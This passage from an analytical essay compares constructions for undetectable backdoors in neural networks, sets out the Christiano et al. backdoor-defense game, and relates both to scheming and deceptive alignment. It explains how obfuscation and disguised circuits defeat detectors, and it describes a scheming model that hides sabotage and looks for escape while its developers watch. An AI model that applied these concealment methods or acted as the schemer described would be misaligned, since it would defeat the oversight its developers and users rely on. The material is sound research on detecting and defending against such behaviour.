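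Eggen and colleagues reduce detection to telling apart two unknown distributions of weights, and they conjecture but do not prove that this is intractable in practice. Their calculation would be exact if the weights of the modified layer were independent and Gaussian, but trained weights are not. They also claim that all trained networks contain usable directions of this kind, but evidence from two architectures is weak support for a claim about all networks.

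### What only obfuscation provides

The last column of the table counts the weights each method adds. For the iO construction, it gives the growth calculated above for turning a network into gates and back, before obfuscation.

| Construction | Models it covers | What the trigger controls | Guarantee against someone who reads the weights | Added size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, 2022 | any classifier | the answer | none, proved only against queries | small |
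| Fourier features, 2022, coded by Collins and colleagues | one random layer, yes-or-no answers | flips the answer | proved, if lattice problems are hard | none |
| Random ReLU network, 2022 | one random layer, yes-or-no answers | pushes the answer one way | proved, if sparse PCA is hard; advantage tends to zero | none |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a frozen random first layer | makes distant inputs collide | proved for tests of any running time; advantage about √(m/n) | none |
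| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | trained image classifiers | sends images to one class | proved against a noise-added baseline, as width grows | none |
| Eggen and colleagues | trained image classifiers | moves images from one class to another | conjectured and tested | none |
| iO, Kalavasis and colleagues | any trained network, including language models | any behaviour that fits in the circuit | proved against obfuscated honest models; negligible advantage | from 1,200-fold for a small classifier to 1.2-million-fold for a language model, before obfuscation |

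Of these, only the iO construction lets a supplier take any trained network, give it any hidden behaviour, and prove that a reader of the weights has a negligible chance of noticing. For classifiers, it also prevents customers from copying the trigger. Each of these properties except the free choice of behaviour also appears in at least one other row, with little or no increase in size.

The same gap exists in language models. Eggen and colleagues report that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. No efficient attacker can find the trigger, even with access to the weights, but the construction does not make the backdoored model indistinguishable from a clean one.

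Nobody has proved that the full combination requires iO. The obfuscation-free methods hide a direction, which is easy to conceal among random numbers, but a hidden policy is a computation and needs weights to carry it out. Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger control over the model than collisions give as an open question.

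## What the size says about hidden behaviour without cost

Backdoors that work without obfuscation leave a model at its usual size, while the iO construction, which has the strongest guarantee, makes it at least a thousand times larger. This could mean that hidden behaviour has drawbacks, or only that proving it hidden does. The answer depends on which drawbacks are considered, since a backdoor can reduce accuracy on clean inputs, add size and running time, make the model harder to produce, or give it a form that arouses suspicion.

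### Four kinds of cost

The iO construction loses almost no accuracy. Turning an L-Lipschitz network into a circuit that reads k binary digits of each input changes the output by at most L/2<sup>k</sup>. Turning the circuit back into a network changes it by at most twice the amount by which the circuit's output can vary between inputs 2<sup>−k</sup> apart. The bounds that Kalavasis and colleagues prove put that variation at 3L/2<sup>k</sup>, so the total change on a clean input is at most

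$$\frac{L}{2^k}+2\cdot\frac{3L}{2^k}=\frac{7L}{2^k}.$$

For L = 1,000 and k = 30, this is less than seven millionths. The classifier can change its answer only if its original output was within that distance of one half.

The rebuilt network holds 1,200 times as many numbers as the original for a small image classifier and 1.2 million times as many for a language model, even before obfuscation adds more.

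The supplier must also build the model by hand, since ordinary training would not produce it. A network gives the same answers on its training examples with or without the seed check, so gradient descent would not reduce the training error by adding one. The construction doesn't produce the hidden behaviour either, so for a language model the supplier must first train or edit the malicious version by some other method.

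The rebuilt network does not look like a trained network, because almost every neuron has two inputs with weights of 1 or −1. The backdoor therefore stays hidden only among models that are also obfuscated.

| Cost | Compared with the ordinary network | Compared with the same network after honest obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean inputs | output changes by at most 7L/2<sup>k</sup> | no difference that an efficient test can find |
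| Size and running time | 1,200 to 1.2 million times as many numbers, before obfuscation | the same, if the honest supplier pads its circuit |
| Producing the model | two conversions, the check and the obfuscation | the check, and a malicious model if the trigger activates one |
| Suspicion | obvious on inspection | none that an efficient test could support |

The theorem concerns the right-hand column, where the backdoor adds almost nothing to the network's size. Almost all the extra size in the left-hand column would also be present if an honest supplier obfuscated the network. The main exception is the signature check, which is much larger than a small classifier, but concealment doesn't depend on it.

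Two other backdoors add no weights but have different drawbacks. The sparse-direction backdoor for trained image classifiers lowered the accuracy of the smaller networks by about six to nine percentage points. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues works only in networks with a frozen random first layer.

### Catching a trigger in use

A bank that can't find a backdoor by inspecting the model might still catch a triggered application when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. The game uses a class of functions, each of which answers yes or no to an n-bit input, and has four steps:

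1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from the distribution.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the distribution.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender gets the function's full description and can draw more inputs to run it on, then has to say which case it is.

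The class is defendable if some detection strategy wins with high probability against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

The trigger is drawn at random, after the attacker has committed to f, because otherwise the defender would have no way to tell the backdoored model from the original. Suppose two loan models agree on every application except one, which the first approves and the second refuses. If the attacker could choose that application as the trigger, either model could be the original and the other its backdoored version, and the defender could not tell which from the models themselves.

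If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and the symbol Θ hides a constant factor. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post explaining the paper, the researchers say that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. The defender can therefore win almost always if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in d.

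The defender wins by training a new model on random inputs labelled by the suspect model, and flagging the given input if the two models disagree on it. The random inputs are unlikely to include any on which f and f\* differ, so the new model learns f even when the defender has f\*. If f and f\* differ on a larger share of inputs, the defender trains several models on smaller samples and takes a majority vote.

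For a backdoor triggered as rarely as a cryptographic one, a single new model is enough. The learning method in the proof is wrong on a random input with probability at most d/m after seeing m − 1 examples. With d = 1,000, a bank could reach 99% confidence with 100,000 records, which can be unlabelled because the suspect model supplies the labels. But if 100,000 people apply for loans and ten of them use the trigger, a 1% error rate could produce about 1,000 false alarms. The learning method also takes exponential time.

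Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can turn random labelled examples of any function in the class into a good approximation of it. The converse is false, at least if programs can consult an ideal random function. Their counterexample is a class of random-looking functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but the class is still defendable because the attacker can't find a valid f\* in it.

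Decision trees are a more natural case where defence takes less work than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and gives its answer at a leaf. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the inputs are uniformly random, and the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2<sup>40</sup>. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so the trigger's two paths together must check at least 40 bits. A random input goes 20 or more levels deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.1%. The trigger's path in the backdoored tree is therefore almost certainly more than 20 levels long, and the defender can flag any input that goes that deep.

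In a decision tree, a rare hidden behaviour shows up in the running time because it takes more steps than usual to reach. A circuit runs every gate on every input, so its running time doesn't reveal the behaviour. A defender could instead look for a part of the circuit that is active only on the trigger, but obfuscation can hide that part.

### How iO defeats the run-time defender

Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and iO exist. Their attacker uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and an input and gives outputs that look random to anyone without the key. If the function is puncturable, the key's owner can make a reduced key that works on every input except one, where the output still looks random to anyone holding only the reduced key.

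The usual construction is a tree of pseudorandom generators. The key is at the root, and each generator stretches one string into two. Each input bit selects one of the two strings, and the output comes from the string at the end of the path. To puncture the key at x\*, the owner gives away the string not selected at each level of the path to x\*, which makes 128 strings for a 128-bit input. These strings are enough to compute every output except the one for x\*.

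The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

- f computes the pseudorandom function, with a one-bit output, from the full key.
- The middle program uses the reduced key and stores the correct output bit for x\*.
- f\* uses the reduced key and stores the wrong bit for x\*.

The programs f and the middle program compute the same function, so iO makes them indistinguishable. The middle program and f\* differ only in the stored bit. An efficient test that told them apart would reveal the correct output at x\*, which looks like a random bit to anyone who has only the reduced key. So no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing at telling f from f\*, which differ on just one of the 2<sup>n</sup> inputs.

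Requiring all the circuits to have the same size was a problem in the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, but it is harmless here because the attacker also chooses the original function and can pad it.

### What this means for models people can build

The theorem rules out an efficient detector that works for every circuit, but it does not show that any particular trained model is impossible to defend. The original function in the theorem's proof is pseudorandom and has no pattern to learn, whereas a model trained on loan records exists only because some procedure could learn from them. A defender who can repeat that procedure with labels from the suspect model has a plausible defence that takes roughly as much computation as one training run. The defence is not guaranteed to work, because success on one task doesn't prove that the whole class of networks is learnable.

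The theorem's programs are also far too large to run. With a 128-bit input and 100,000 gates for each generator, the tree needs about 13 million gates. At the 80 minutes per gate estimated for Diamond iO's slow inner layer, one evaluation would take nearly 2,000 years. A network that fits on today's computers cannot contain such a program if the supplier uses a known obfuscator with a security proof.

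Small size doesn't guarantee a defence either. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a cheap disguise that defeats one plausible test. The original formula on n bits is a single AND gate,

$$f(x)=x_n\,x_{n-1},$$

where writing two variables side by side means AND. The backdoored formula gives a different answer only when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. The obvious way to write it is

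$$f^*(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}\;\lor\;x_n\,x_{n-1}.$$

A defender could catch this trigger by watching the first part, which equals 1 on only about one random input in 2<sup>n−1</sup>. But the same function can also be written as

$$f^*(x)=(\ldots((x_1\lor x_nx_2)\,x_2\lor x_nx_3)\,x_3\lor\cdots\lor x_nx_{n-1})\,x_{n-1}.$$

On a random input, every gate in the disguised version receives every pattern of inputs with probability at least 1/8, so no gate receives an unusual pattern when the trigger arrives. For n = 100, the obvious version has 100 gates and the disguised version has 294. A defender could simplify the formula before testing it, so the disguise has none of iO's security. But it makes the formula only about three times larger, and it defeats the test it was designed for.

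In its post, ARC similarly considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce an obfuscated punctured pseudorandom function. ARC finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, since people can't read most networks anyway.

They also point out that a developer has more information than the defender in the game, because the developer can watch the whole training process. In the iO construction, a defender with the full key could find the trigger at once by comparing the model's answer with the true one. A bank that buys a finished model from Snoogle has no record of the training process.

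### Whether training disfavours hidden motives

ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to get the opportunity to behave badly later. Nobody plants this behaviour, so the relevant factors are those that make training more or less likely to produce it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power. He estimated a probability of about 25% that a model would be scheming if it were goal-directed, somewhat better than human level, aware of its situation, and trained with the standard methods of the time. One reason he didn't go higher is that scheming uses computation, and training might favour models that use that computation on the task instead.

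Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra reasoning that scheming can require. The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to keep checking whether it could escape or take over, while its developers may be setting traps for it. If it sabotages its developers' work while they are watching, it has to hide the sabotage. Carlsmith compares this to spying on the Manhattan Project, where pretending to be loyal was easier than sabotaging the project undetected. A schemer can leave out the sabotage, but then it is less dangerous until it tries to escape or take over.

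Carlsmith gives the example of a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 computational steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along with training takes ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1% of the sequence. But a schemer's goal can be simpler, because almost any long-term goal gives a reason to perform well. Carlsmith estimates that storing a more complicated goal, such as honesty, takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity.

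This comparison is weak evidence, as Carlsmith says. It compares a share of steps with a share of parameters, and nobody knows how training trades one for the other. A model with memory might not need to repeat the decision for every input. It might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, adding no sequential steps. The lattice version of the 2022 signature backdoor runs in parallel like this and adds no depth to a deep network, but checking a signature is a fixed calculation, much easier than judging whether an escape would succeed.

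Even a real difference of 0.1% matters only if training is sensitive to it. Carlsmith calls the room for such inefficiencies "slack". He notes that the length of a model's scratchpad, where it writes out its reasoning, or the point at which training stops could easily have a larger effect. Developers could reduce slack by putting models under time pressure or limiting their computing power, but this might also make them less capable.

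*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* is a reply to Carlsmith that expects speed to matter even less than he does. It considers DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering. The post predicts, with 75% confidence, that if the model began each scratchpad with a short passage of scheming, a similar amount of training would not remove the passage, even with a mild penalty for long answers. Nobody there reports running the experiment.

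The post nevertheless puts the chance of scheming at about 15% for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold, down from the 25% its author might have guessed in 2022. The main reason is that these models learn most of what they know from human text, in which helpful authors who secretly scheme while solving mathematics problems are very rare. Also, the same weights produce both short and long answers, so good behaviour in one probably carries over to the other. A commenter objected that one of OpenAI's models reasoned at length about how its training would score it, but attributed R1's lack of scheming to the absence of hidden goals. On this account, a model's training data protects against hidden motives, while the computation those motives need offers little protection.

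### Two readings of the size blowup

The size increase could be taken as evidence that hidden behaviour takes a lot of resources. The network grows by a factor of 1,200 before obfuscation starts, far more than the 0.1% in Carlsmith's example. On that reading, if training is sensitive to a fraction of a percent, it should certainly avoid a thousandfold increase.

The growth comes from the obfuscation rather than the hidden behaviour, since the honest obfuscated model is just as large. Adding a complete malicious language model would only double the circuit, a small increase compared with the growth from obfuscation. A model that hides a motive also doesn't need a cryptographic proof that nobody can find it, as long as it escapes the inspections people actually carry out.

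The size blowup may instead come from provably concealing the backdoor from someone who reads the weights, while the behaviour itself can require little extra size. The 2022 signature backdoor adds little to a large model, although there is no proof that it stays hidden from someone who inspects the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues contrast their construction with a large literature on data poisoning, in which an attacker changes only some of the training examples. The developer's own training then creates the backdoor, and the network keeps its architecture and number of weights.

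It is less clear how little training it takes to instil a hidden motive. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* claims that a few megabytes of example transcripts would be enough to produce a human-like schemer, compared with terabytes of weights in the base model, but gives no measurement. Data poisoning can train a model to produce a rare behaviour in response to a trigger, but the attacker chooses the trigger and provides the examples. A schemer would have to develop its goal and its judgement about when to act without anyone teaching them. The ease of planting backdoors is therefore only weak evidence that scheming arises easily.

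Provable concealment adds nothing to the size for some limited behaviours, such as the collisions that Bogdanov and colleagues plant. The size blowup comes from concealing an arbitrary computation in an arbitrary trained network with the tools cryptographers have now. This is a much narrower case than hidden behaviour in general, and training does not push networks towards this kind of concealment.

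### If obfuscation gets cheaper

Today's obfuscators are early designs, and a better one could remove much of their overhead. But the supplier would still have to turn the network into gates and back. For a language model, even with a perfect obfuscator and one-bit weights and signals, the rebuilt model would hold about 30,000 times as many numbers as the original.

The reply fails for small models. The image classifier would have about 30 million numbers after conversion, or about nine billion with a signature check, and ordinary hardware can run a network of either size. A bank's loan classifier is closer in size to the image classifier than to a language model. Whether the original scenario is practical therefore depends much more on the obfuscator's overhead than on the conversion.

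A supplier who delivers a program instead of a network avoids converting back, but has to explain why the product isn't a network.

More efficient obfuscation would not by itself make the backdoor less conspicuous, since even a rebuilt classifier of 30 million numbers looks nothing like a trained one. But if obfuscation became efficient enough for many honest firms to protect their weights with it, buyers would get used to unreadable models, and Snoogle's would no longer stand out.

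Lower obfuscation overhead would matter less for motives that arise in training than for backdoors that someone plants. Training does not run an obfuscator, and a faster one would not change which behaviour gradient descent reinforces. Networks would still be hard to interpret for ordinary reasons, but developers would still have the training data and the record of how each network was produced.
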